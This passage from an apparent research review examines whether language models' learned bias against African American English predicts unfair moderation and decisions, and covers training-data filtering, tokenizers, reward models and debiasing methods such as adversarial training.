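|---|---|---|---|
| False positives on Jigsaw comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
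| False positives on HateXplain posts | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of the model's own writing | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

All nine correlations are positive after the change, and their average rises from 0.11 to 0.39. Many are still not statistically significant, and the high correlation of 0.91 comes from only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuited to writing text. The researchers also chose the toxic words from the Jigsaw comments, which could have inflated the correlations between the bias measure and the Jigsaw test. But those correlations remained among the weakest, so the choice of words is unlikely to explain the improvement.

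Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, that many measures of learned bias are incompatible with each other, and that their results depend heavily on the sentence templates, the word lists and the way the tester extracts a word's vector. Measures of unfairness can be unstable too. When Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts many times, raising the setting that controls randomness, without changing the model, increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

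Unstable measures weaken any correlation between them. A standard formula in statistics gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the correlation between two equally good versions of the same measure, such as two association tests with different word lists. If the true correlation between bias and unfairness is 0.8 and each measure has a reliability of 0.4, researchers will on average observe a correlation of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. In a study of 13 or 19 models, they could easily mistake that for no correlation. But random error of this kind only pulls a correlation towards zero, so it can't explain why some changes to the embeddings reduced bias and increased unfairness, unless those results were due to chance.

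### Labelled examples and prompts

Another possible explanation is that the labelled examples used in fine-tuning bring in their own bias, which may matter more than anything the model had learned before. Steed and colleagues tried to separate the effects of fine-tuning and earlier learning in RoBERTa. They used two tasks, identifying people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed and judging whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic.

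The results appear to support the bias transfer hypothesis. Across 28 occupations, RoBERTa's associations between each job and "he" or "she" correlated at 0.43 with the gap in how well the finished classifier recognized men and women in that job. Across 50 words for social groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", negative associations correlated at 0.59 with false positives.

The researchers then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. In the most drastic change, they replaced everything it had learned, including any associations between gender and occupation, with random numbers. After fine-tuning on the biographies, the randomized model had almost the same pattern of unfairness across occupations as the original, with a correlation of 0.93. On the Wikipedia comments, the correlation was 0.64. The randomized model was also less accurate than the original, especially on the comments (67% compared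 with 94%).

An established method for removing bias from RoBERTa made little difference to the biography task either. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one. Most of the original correlation seems to arise because the web pages that RoBERTa first learned from reflect the same culture as the labelled examples. In a statistical analysis that included both RoBERTa's earlier associations and bias in the labelled examples, the bias in the examples explained more of the unfairness. For the comments, the false positive rate was 3.7% higher with an increase of one standard deviation in negative associations with a group, and 6.3% higher with an increase of only 10% in how often the toxic examples mentioned the group.

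But RoBERTa did rely on what it had learned from the web when the labelled comments gave it no examples to learn from. In another test, Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of the 50 groups from those comments. The original RoBERTa still over-flagged much the same groups as before (a correlation of 0.93), and it classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The empty model lost the pattern almost completely (a correlation of 0.09).

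This makes the result less reassuring for current tools. A moderation tool that works from a written policy, or a chatbot that an employer asks to rank applicants, may have been given no labelled examples of the task. If models rely more on learned associations when they have fewer examples, those associations should matter more in such tools than in the fine-tuned classifiers of 2022.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found very strong correlations when they tested models this way. They gave four models, the largest being Llama 3 70B, sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They measured this once from the model's word probabilities and once from its answers to a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between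 the two measures was at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate test with questions about other groups, the correlations were also very high for age and socioeconomic status, but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

Using the same measure twice avoids the problem of mismatched measures, but it makes the finding less surprising. The sentences were also the same both times, so the test comes close to asking a model the same question in two formats. The result shows that a prompt doesn't change the pattern of a model's stereotypes about occupations, but not that these stereotypes predict what happens when the model assesses a CV.

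The correlation can also be high even when bias has fallen a lot. In sentences where the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, Llama 3 8B's average bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3% when it received the question as a prompt, but the occupations with the strongest bias were mostly the same. A correlation across occupations within one model also doesn't show whether less biased models give fairer results. Four models are too few to answer that, and the paper prints identical figures for two of them in one condition, probably by mistake.

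### Changing the model to change the results

The most direct test of step 3 is to reduce a model's bias and see who benefits. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* with three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. They retrained each on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" until it gave "women" and "men" nearly equal probabilities. In Llama, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

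They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from short descriptions, and measured fairness between men and women in three ways. Across three models, three tasks and three measures, the retrained models were fairer than the original models in 23 of 27 comparisons. Their accuracy did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that learned bias sometimes affects results, but the improvements were much smaller than the reductions in bias. On the income task, the gap in error rates fell from 0.300 to 0.280 for Llama, from 0.315 to 0.280 for Gemma and from 0.399 to 0.362 for Phi. Reducing Llama's measured bias by around 90% therefore reduced unfairness by only 7%. On the credit task, which had few examples, Llama's gap grew from 0.130 to 0.240.

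The questions and tasks were also closely matched, since both concerned sex and money, and the descriptions stated each person's sex. The main comparison was with models that had no extra training. A model retrained on something unrelated would have been a useful control, because any retraining might shift such small gaps a little.

An experiment on AAE shows why such a control matters. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on the Founta collection of abusive tweets while discouraging it from relying on dialect. They then trained it further on the Davidson collection without that constraint. They tested it on AAE tweets, all of which they assumed were harmless, and it left 81.2% unflagged, compared with 78.8% for a model trained only on the Davidson collection.

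This small gain may not be a success for step 3, because extra training alone may account for most of it. In later versions of the experiment, the researchers gave RoBERTa extra training on other collections without trying to reduce bias, and these models left between 80.7% and 81.1% of the tweets unflagged. The experiment also reduced a bias that RoBERTa would have picked up from labelled tweets, not one it had already learned from ordinary text. Jin and colleagues had clearer success in reducing false alarms on harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims.

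### Surnames in current models

Most of these studies used models that are now several generations old. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, with surnames from Chile, where some surnames are typical of the elite. To measure association, the test gave each model only a surname and had it divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige or types of school. All eight models gave elite names more high-status points than common names, by 6 to 62 points, and the difference was significant in seven. Rare names without elite associations did not produce the same effect, so rarity alone does not explain the difference.

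To measure decisions, the test gave each model made-up profiles of people applying for a university place, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. The same profile appeared with an elite surname and with a common one.

| Model | Elite advantage in status points | Elite advantage in decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 |
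| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 |

For five of the models, the difference in decisions was practically zero under a limit set in advance. The two GPT models' results varied too much to tell, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite names very slightly. The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but this is weak evidence because, with eight models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Almost none of the models favoured elite names, so there was also very little unfairness to predict. The rows for Gemini and Claude are stronger evidence, since they show that a model can have a very strong association without it affecting its decisions.

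When the models could decline to guess status from a surname, GPT-5.4 Mini declined every time, though it strongly favoured elite names when it had to divide the points. Gemini always made the guess for elite names. Neither model gave applicants noticeably higher scores because of their surnames, so whether a model would state a stereotype also poorly predicted its decisions.

The profiles made it fairly easy for the model to be fair, however, because each one contained four relevant pieces of evidence and most of the tests specified how much weight to give each piece. Abdullah X also tried leaving out the weights and still found no reliable advantage for elite names. A real application can be vaguer, with a thin CV or a personal statement that leaves more to the reader's impression. The finding also concerns names, which a model can recognize and set aside, whereas a dialect appears throughout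 a person's writing.

### No link, an unreliable link or mismatched measures

The evidence strongly suggests that learned bias can affect results. In RoBERTa's treatment of the word "gay", an earlier association clearly decided the result, and the retrained models in Arzaghi and colleagues' study probably provide other examples. Cabello and colleagues put "independence" in their title, and their thought experiment proves that bias and unfairness can occur separately. But it uses only one imaginary population, so it can't show that they always do.

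Mismatched measures explain part of the confusion. Correlations became stronger when Cao and colleagues matched toxic words with toxic results, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found their one clear positive link where both tests used careers. But the more closely a test of inherent bias resembles one task, the less it reveals about other tasks, until it is only a test of that task. The surname study also matched its measures reasonably well, since status might sway a selection committee, and it still found almost no effect on decisions.

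The results best fit an unreliable link between learned bias and unfair results. Learned associations seem to matter when the task depends on the same words, when labelled examples are missing and when the input contains little other evidence. Their effect can disappear when the model has labelled examples or clear criteria. A developer therefore can't infer from an association score whether a tool is fair. A high score is still a useful warning about where to look for unfairness, particularly in tools that rely on a prompt alone.

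### Is African American English a special case?

Most of the tests above concern words for a group, such as "she", "gay" or a surname, whereas the bias against AAE concerns the way a group writes. This difference matters for the thought experiment, in which northerners never use the word "northern". Speakers of AAE do use habitual "be" and "finna", which people who write in other varieties seldom use. Cabello and colleagues found little support for the assumption that a group uses the words in question more often or differently, but for AAE that assumption is true almost by definition.

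Suppose northerners use a neutral word of their own, "finna", in place of "eastern", and it makes up a quarter of what they write. Nobody else uses it, and the classifier has learned to treat it as negative. The classifier's accuracy is 75% for northerners and 100% for everyone else. Correcting this association raises accuracy for northerners to 100% without lowering it for anyone else. With "northern", by contrast, the engineer either failed to help northerners or helped them but made results worse for southerners.

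Applying this to AAE is an inference. The paper on independence doesn't discuss the dialect, beyond treating reclaimed slurs as an exception, and Steed and colleagues warn that their own findings may not apply to bias against AAE. The inference is also incomplete, because labels can override the association. The classifier may unlearn its mistake without the engineer's help if the labelled examples correctly mark "finna" as neutral. It may also relearn the mistake after the engineer has removed it, if the examples mark the word as offensive, as the annotators of the Davidson collection did with most AAE tweets.

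Removing a model's bias against AAE before training it on such labels would therefore probably change the resulting classifier little. It is more plausible that learned bias predicts unfair results in language models that moderate from a written policy, without training on labeled posts. Even so, such a model might associate AAE with rude people and still correctly classify a particular post as breaking no rule, much as the surnames did not affect Gemini's output.

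Researchers could test this directly. They would use matched guise probing on a range of current models to measure how strongly each one links AAE with adjectives such as "rude" and "aggressive". Each model would then apply the same moderation policy to harmless posts in AAE and SAE. Speakers of AAE would decide which AAE posts are harmless. If inherent bias predicts unfairness anywhere, the models with the strongest associations should have the largest gaps in false positive rates. The researchers would need about 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, compared with the 19 that Cao and colleagues used.

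## Why bias is hard to remove from human-written text

Learned bias seems to matter most in tools that rely only on a prompt, because they have no labelled examples to override it. One remedy would be to remove the prejudice from the text before a model learns from it, instead of altering the model afterwards. There are four arguments that this is harder than it sounds, and a reasonable objection to each.

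### Training rewards a match with the text

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the text. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a text of n words it is

loss = −(1/n) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

A word that the model assigned a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, and a word that it assigned 10% adds 2.3 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

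Suppose "the nurse said that" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss on that word is −0.9 × ln q − 0.1 × ln(1 − q).

| Probability of "she" | Probability of "he" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
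| 99% | 1% | 0.47 |

A model's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the shares in the text. Predicting an even split doubles the loss, and exaggerating the stereotype to 99% also raises it. The model that best predicts skewed text therefore has the same skew.

However, keeping any one biased association lowers a model's loss only slightly. Moving a prediction from 90% to an even split raises the loss on that word by 0.37 nats. If such a choice comes up once in 10,000 words, the average loss rises by about 0.00004 nats, while a small language model's loss on web text is around 2.6. A developer could therefore add a penalty for unequal treatment with almost no effect on overall prediction. But someone has to write the penalty, and it covers only the cases they thought of. A penalty for nurses may miss midwives, and one for names may miss dialect. Ordinary training therefore doesn't make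 bias disappear, though training designed to remove it might.

### Harmless sentences with a harmful total

"The nurse said that she was tired" is not a prejudiced sentence, and neither are 89 others like it. The bias lies in how often nurses are "she" across the whole text, so a search for prejudiced sentences would find nothing to delete.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a cleaned collection of 365 million web documents. They put about 294,000 questions to a question-answering model trained on C4. Each question compared people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities with the most favourable answers and "Arab" among those with the least. The researchers then counted positive and negative words in the paragraphs of C4 that mention either group. Of the 3.4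 million such words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% of the 1.2 million near "Arab".

About 412,000 of the words near "Arab" were therefore negative. To reach 73.2% by deletion alone, a developer would have to remove about 123,000 of them, or 30%, and nobody could say which ones to remove. Some presumably come from reports of war, where a word like "killed" counts as negative whoever the victims were. Deleting those reports would also remove information about what had happened to Arab people from the model's training data.

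The choice of text does make a difference. In the *New York Times* articles in C4, the gap between the two groups was 4.5 points instead of 7.5, and in articles from Al Jazeera there was none. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also changed the bias of word embeddings by removing up to 5% of the training sentences. But each example concerns one association chosen in advance. Dodge and colleagues suggest selecting websites as a possible remedy, but expect this to be very challenging for many biases at once. They also did not retrain the model on different text, so they found a correlation between the skew in C4 and the model's answers but could not show that one caused the other.

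### The same text carries knowledge

If a developer deleted sentences until half the nurses in the text were men, the model would learn something false about who works in hospitals. Removing insults from the text causes a similar problem, because a moderation tool built on the model could hardly recognize insults that were missing from its training data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training small, billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained every model on the same amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, for some of them. These posts made up 5% to 25% of those models' training text. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognizing toxic statements, and a moderate amount even raised scores on a test of general knowledge.

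The models trained on more 4chan data wrote more toxic text, but correction worked better on them. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' replies to ToxiGen prompts.

| Treatment | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues think that a model with enough examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, rather than with the same internal numbers it uses for unrelated ideas, so toxicity is easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, the benefits shrank under most treatments. The study measured toxicity, which is not the same as bias against a group, using a service that tends to score AAE as toxic.

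A model that has learned a stereotype does not necessarily use it, as the test with Chilean surnames showed. This weakens the argument as a claim about behaviour. It is still a good argument against deleting the evidence of a prejudice, because the model would need that evidence to recognize the prejudice.

### Groups that nobody names

Deleting every mention of race from a text would still leave clues to the writer's race. Suppose one writer in eight belongs to some group, so the odds that a given text comes from the group are 1 to 7. The text contains five clues, perhaps a habitual "be", a school, a street, a church and a singer, and each is twice as common in the group's writing as in other people's. If the clues are independent, the odds become 2⁵ = 32 to 7, a probability of 82%. Real clues overlap, since people on the same street often attend the same school, so five would raise the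 probability less than this, but a page of writing contains far more than five.

A model that can infer a writer's group may not act on that information, and sometimes it should have it, for instance to understand the gardener whose tomatoes "be dying". A developer who wants to keep that ability cannot aim for a model that doesn't recognize dialect. The developer has to remove the inference from "this person writes AAE" to "this person is rude", and the model learns both halves of that inference from ordinary text.

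### When cleaning makes matters worse

Developers clean their training text, mainly to remove abuse, pornography and junk. C4 excludes every document that contains any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and the spelling of the n-word common in African American English.

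Dodge and colleagues recovered the deleted documents and estimated their dialect with the model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from tweets. The list had removed 42% of the documents in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of white-aligned documents. In a sample of the deleted documents, only about 31% were on largely sexual topics, and others were about medicine, science or law. Of the documents that remained, 97.8% were white-aligned and 0.07% were in AAE.

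However, the word list is not the main reason AAE is so scarce. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that AAE would have made up only 0.11% of C4 without the list. The paper examined 12 collections of training text and estimated that AAE made up between 0.007% of documents, in RedPajama, and 0.18%, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, a baseline that keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

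These are rough estimates, because a dialect model built from tweets does badly on web pages. Three native speakers of AAE read 1,054 of the supposed AAE documents from C4. They found recognizable features of AAE in 44.7% of the documents that the dialect model had given a 50% to 60% probability of AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it had given a probability of at least 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true shares could be less than half of those reported, unless the dialect model also missed many documents that do contain AAE.

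The AAE that remains is not always written by AAE speakers, either. The three readers thought that 51% of the documents with AAE features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements, including one that urged readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the supposed AAE documents shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. A model that learns AAE from lyrics and marketing might well overuse its most noticeable features, as GPT-4o-mini did with habitual "be" in its invented tweets.

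#### Filters that learn from other text

Many developers now use trained filters instead of word lists, or alongside them. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web texts that the dialect model had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE or white-aligned, and 13 of them favoured the white-aligned texts. But if most of the high-scoring AAE texts in C4 had no AAE features, many of these probably had none either. Some may have been rejected for good reason, as a list of rappers' names would be. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how filters treat web pages associated with Black culture than of how they treat the dialect.

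There are still good reasons to expect such filters to be biased against AAE. A toxicity filter reproduces the judgements of the people who labelled its training examples. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used filters trained on the same Jigsaw comments as toxic-bert, which rated AAE tweets as more toxic than SAE ones. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open multilingual model, removed the 5% of documents in each of nine languages that a classifier rated most toxic. A fault in a moderation tool can therefore affect the text used to train later language models.

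Quality filters may matter more. Some keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or other approved sources. Others discard text to which a language model assigns low probability, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this keeps text similar to the filter's own training data and removes minority dialects. The loss can compound, because a model trained on little AAE will assign it low probability, and a filter based on that model will leave even less AAE for the next one. Results for queer slang are consistent with this. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), how well a model predicted a slang term correlated with the quality scores of sentences containing it, but not significantly with their toxicity scores.

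Filters also differ in whose mentions they remove most. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured how many mentions of well-known people each filter removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while a quality filter removed 33.1% for women and 44.6% for men. In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what four common filters flagged. One filter had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for ordinary text.

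#### Fewer friendly examples

Cleaning could even strengthen a bad association. A collection might contain 600 friendly posts in AAE and 100 posts by outsiders who mock the dialect without swearing. If half of the friendly posts contain a word on the list, the filter removes those 300 posts and none of the hostile ones. The hostile share of posts with AAE features then rises from 14% (100 of 700) to 25% (100 of 400).

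It is unclear how often this happens. In C4, the word list seems to have reduced the share of stereotyped texts instead, based on the judgments of readers in a study by Deas and colleagues. The readers still judged 24.5% of the remaining AAE texts to be stereotyped, but they agreed with each other no better than chance, so the comparison is weak. There is much better evidence that cleaning makes AAE scarcer than that it makes the remainder more hostile.

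### Following a dialect through a model

If training text contains so little AAE, a model should have trouble with it at every stage. *The Dialect Tax*, published in August 2026, tested this by giving models matched texts in SAE and AAE.

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments, before a model processes it. It might keep "building" whole and cut "buildin'" into three fragments. Tweets in AAE needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions across seven tokenizers. At that rate, a hundred-word message has seven extra tokens, which adds slightly to the cost where companies charge by the token.

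The study tested whether this cutting caused the later problems by giving nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models the same reasoning problems letter by letter instead. The gap in accuracy between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way words are cut when a model reads a problem does not explain the gap. A poor tokenizer could still have done harm during training, because all nine models learned from text that was already cut into tokens.

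The models also encoded dialect internally. As a model works, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it derives its next word. A simple classifier could identify from the hidden state at the answer whether the problem had been in SAE or AAE, with at least 99% accuracy in every model, and still at least 86% when the models read letter by letter. This strongly supports the argument that deleting group names cannot hide a group. It provides little evidence about prejudice, because a model that merely registered the spelling "buildin'" would give the same result.

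#### A higher loss and a different lesson

The study next tested versions of the nine models that had not been trained as chatbots. Their loss was about 0.56 nats higher on the AAE problems than on the SAE ones. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability about 1.75 times as high in SAE as in AAE.

Ordinary training does little to close such a gap. If AAE makes up 0.07% of the training text, a loss 0.56 nats higher on AAE raises the average loss by only 0.0004 nats, which a developer watching the average would not notice.

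A model learns from a text by using the text's gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with each of the model's internal numbers. Two texts that would change the model in the same way have gradients with a cosine similarity of 1. When the same problem was written in Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE), the average similarity was 0.35, lower than the 0.57 between two unrelated SAE problems. Deleting 15% of the letters in an SAE problem reduced its similarity to the original to 0.36, about the same effect as changing the dialect.

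*The Dialect Tax* interprets this as a sign that models find AAE harder to learn from. The numbers support only the narrower conclusion that the two dialects would change a model in different ways. Those changes should differ somewhat, because a model has to learn the forms of AAE as well as the content of the problem. The "unrelated" SAE problems also came from the same benchmark, so shared phrasing probably raised their similarity.

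#### The effect on answers

Finally, the study compared accuracy on the reasoning problems. AAE lowered it by an average of 3.09 percentage points, while random typing noise and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Deleting 15% of the letters made the problems harder to predict than AAE did, yet lowered accuracy less, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't account for the loss in accuracy with AAE.

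Larger models had the gap too. When it wrote out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAE. The study did not cover the stronger models OpenAI has since released.

The study's main claim is that the disadvantage builds up at every step, but its design cannot quite establish that. It trained no models, so it could find a gap at each stage but not determine which stage created it. The language models whose internal workings it examined were small, with at most 12 billion parameters. Some of the dialect text came from a program that applies grammatical rules to SAE, and speakers may not write that way. Even so, the results suggest that improving only the tokenizer would probably leave most of the gap in place.

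### What reward models prefer

Preference training may not correct this bias. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers in AAE, the chatbot will learn to avoid AAE.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to translate the questions and answers into AAE and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by an average of four points, and the drop was statistically significant in 12. In one case, a model correctly scored a refusal higher when the question, in SAE, was about a partner's iPhone PIN. When the question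 became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model gave the higher score to the answer that included the number.

All 17 reward models also favoured answers in SAE over the same answers in AAE, even when the question was in AAE. This need not harm users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. However, it is harder to defend choosing the wrong answer because of the dialect.

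*The Dialect Tax* found no such consistent penalty in its ten reward models. The models gave higher scores on programming problems when the question was in SAE, and on logic and planning problems when it was in AAE. Scores in mathematics did not differ significantly. All these effects were small. When the study scored single tokens without context, tokens found only in dialect texts scored higher than tokens found only in SAE.

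The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different things. *The Dialect Tax* varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, so it measured whether a correct answer loses points because of how the user writes. The clearest penalty in Mire and colleagues' study was for answers written in AAE. A reward model can give lower scores to chatbot replies written in AAE without penalizing replies to questions written in AAE.

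The results also depend on the source of the AAE text. Mire and colleagues repeated one comparison with 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. This time, six of the 17 models preferred SAE, nine preferred AAE, and two had no significant preference. The translation rules sometimes produce odd spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", and speakers rated an earlier sample of such translations about three out of five for naturalness. Some of the apparent bias against AAE may therefore be a response to poor imitations of it. But this comparison isn't decisive either, because the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no question attached, which reward models do not normally score.

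The results suggest that preference training steers chatbots towards replying in SAE, but they do not show that it consistently penalizes people who write in AAE. Because the preferences vary so much, preference training is also unlikely to close the gaps left by earlier training.

### Curated and machine-written text

Developers can train on more carefully chosen sources than text scraped from the web, but those sources can be biased too. In a review of 55 technical reports on language models, Stranisci and Hardmeier describe this older practice of selecting good sources and give the example of BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They put RoBERTa in the same category, although its training text also included news and pages linked from Reddit. RoBERTa was still among the models that associated AAE with negative adjectives in Hofmann and colleagues' tests. Reputable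 writing also has skewed totals, and it contains very little AAE, as the figure for FineWeb-Edu shows.

Curation would be more likely to work if developers deliberately chose sources that include AAE. Deas and colleagues found that most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversation than lyrics or tweets, so transcripts would often survive cleaning. But they are hard to find. The set used by Deas and colleagues has 11,787 short passages, while C4 has 365 million documents. A developer could repeat the transcripts many times during training, or save them for the end, but the model would still be learning a whole dialect from a small number of speakers.

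Developers can cheaply generate any amount of machine-written text and specify what it should contain. In the example of the nurse, adding 80 sentences with "he" would make the split even. Unlike deletion, this removes no knowledge from the text. But it works only for associations that someone has thought to list, and the developer has to decide whether the split should be even or match the actual workforce.

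For AAE the method is less promising, because the models that would write the text were trained on the same web. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, all six models tested found a continuation in SAE more probable than one in AAE, even when the preceding text was in AAE. The results were more mixed when the models had to choose between two continuations. After AAE text, Phi-4 picked SAE 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 picked AAE 63.4% of the time. A model that does keep to the dialect may still write stereotypes, like those that filled their invented life stories with absent fathers and basketball. A model trained on such stories would learn the same stereotypes.

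Collections of supposedly human text already contain machine-written text. The largest source in C4 is a patent website, and more than a tenth of its patents come from offices that require a language other than English, so most of those are probably machine translations. Deas and colleagues had readers judge C4 documents with AAE features. Of the documents the readers thought unlikely to come from a native speaker, 70% did not seem to them to be written by a person.

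The most useful addition to the training data would be ordinary writing and conversation by AAE speakers. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without the speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk, and they want AAE speakers to help choose the sources. Collecting text this way would be slower and more expensive than downloading more web pages.

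## What attempts at removal have changed

Most attempts to remove bias start from a finished model or an existing set of labelled posts, not from new training text. A method may weaken a model's associations with a group but leave a tool that uses the model just as unfair, or it may make the tool fairer without weakening those associations. It may also make the model worse at something else.

### Taking gender out of word vectors

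Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues proposed an early method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They compared the vectors of pairs such as "she" and "he" to find the direction in an embedding along which words differ by gender. They then removed that direction from every word that should be neutral, leaving words such as "mother" alone. If v is a word's vector and g is the gender direction, with length 1, the new vector is

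v′ = v − (v · g) × g

In a toy embedding whose first number measures gender, the formula sets that number to zero:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| hairdresser | (2, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| engineer | (−3, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
| captain | (−2, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 4) |

None of the four words now leans towards "she" or "he", so an association test based on those two words would show no bias. But "nurse" still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with "hairdresser" and 0 with "engineer". Anyone who knows that "hairdresser" used to lean female can guess that "nurse" did too.

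Gonen and Goldberg found the same thing in real embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). Words that had leaned towards the same gender still clustered together after treatment, and a classifier could usually predict which gender a word had leaned towards. A program built on the treated vectors could therefore still pick up the old pattern. This may be one reason Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues saw no consistent gain in fairness when they adjusted vectors.

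### Hiding dialect from a classifier

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to stop a classifier from using dialect. In their network, an encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses the list to predict whether the tweet is abusive. A third part, the adversary, uses the same list to predict whether the tweet is in AAE.

The encoder and classifier first train together in the usual way. Training then alternates between two steps. In one, the adversary learns to detect AAE. In the other, the encoder learns to keep the adversary's estimate at 50%, while the classifier goes on learning the labels. The quantity to minimise in this second step is

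α × (loss on the abuse labels) + (1 − α) × (loss for moving the adversary away from 50%)

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so hiding the dialect counted 19 times as much as matching the labels. They trained one version on the Founta collection and another on the Davidson collection. They tested each version on AAE tweets from its own collection and on 20,000 other tweets associated with African American users, all of which they assumed were harmless. The table gives the false positive rates for "abusive" or "offensive".

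| Training collection | Test tweets | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE, same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | 20,000 others | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | AAE, same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | 20,000 others | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the Founta labels, false positives fell by 3.2 and 2.2 points, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. With the Davidson labels, false positives rose. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the test set, in which annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic, leaving only 49 that the method could improve. That makes the third row of the table unreliable but does not explain the small increase among the 20,000 other tweets. A more likely reason is that the training labels were just as skewed, so the classifier was trained on almost no AAE labelled harmless.

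The method also did not hide the dialect very well. The adversary's accuracy at detecting AAE fell by between 2 and 10 points. Further training hid the dialect better, but the classifier's own accuracy then dropped sharply.

### Changing the labels

If the labels are at fault, correcting them should work better than hiding dialect from a classifier trained on them. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using RoBERTa on the Founta collection.

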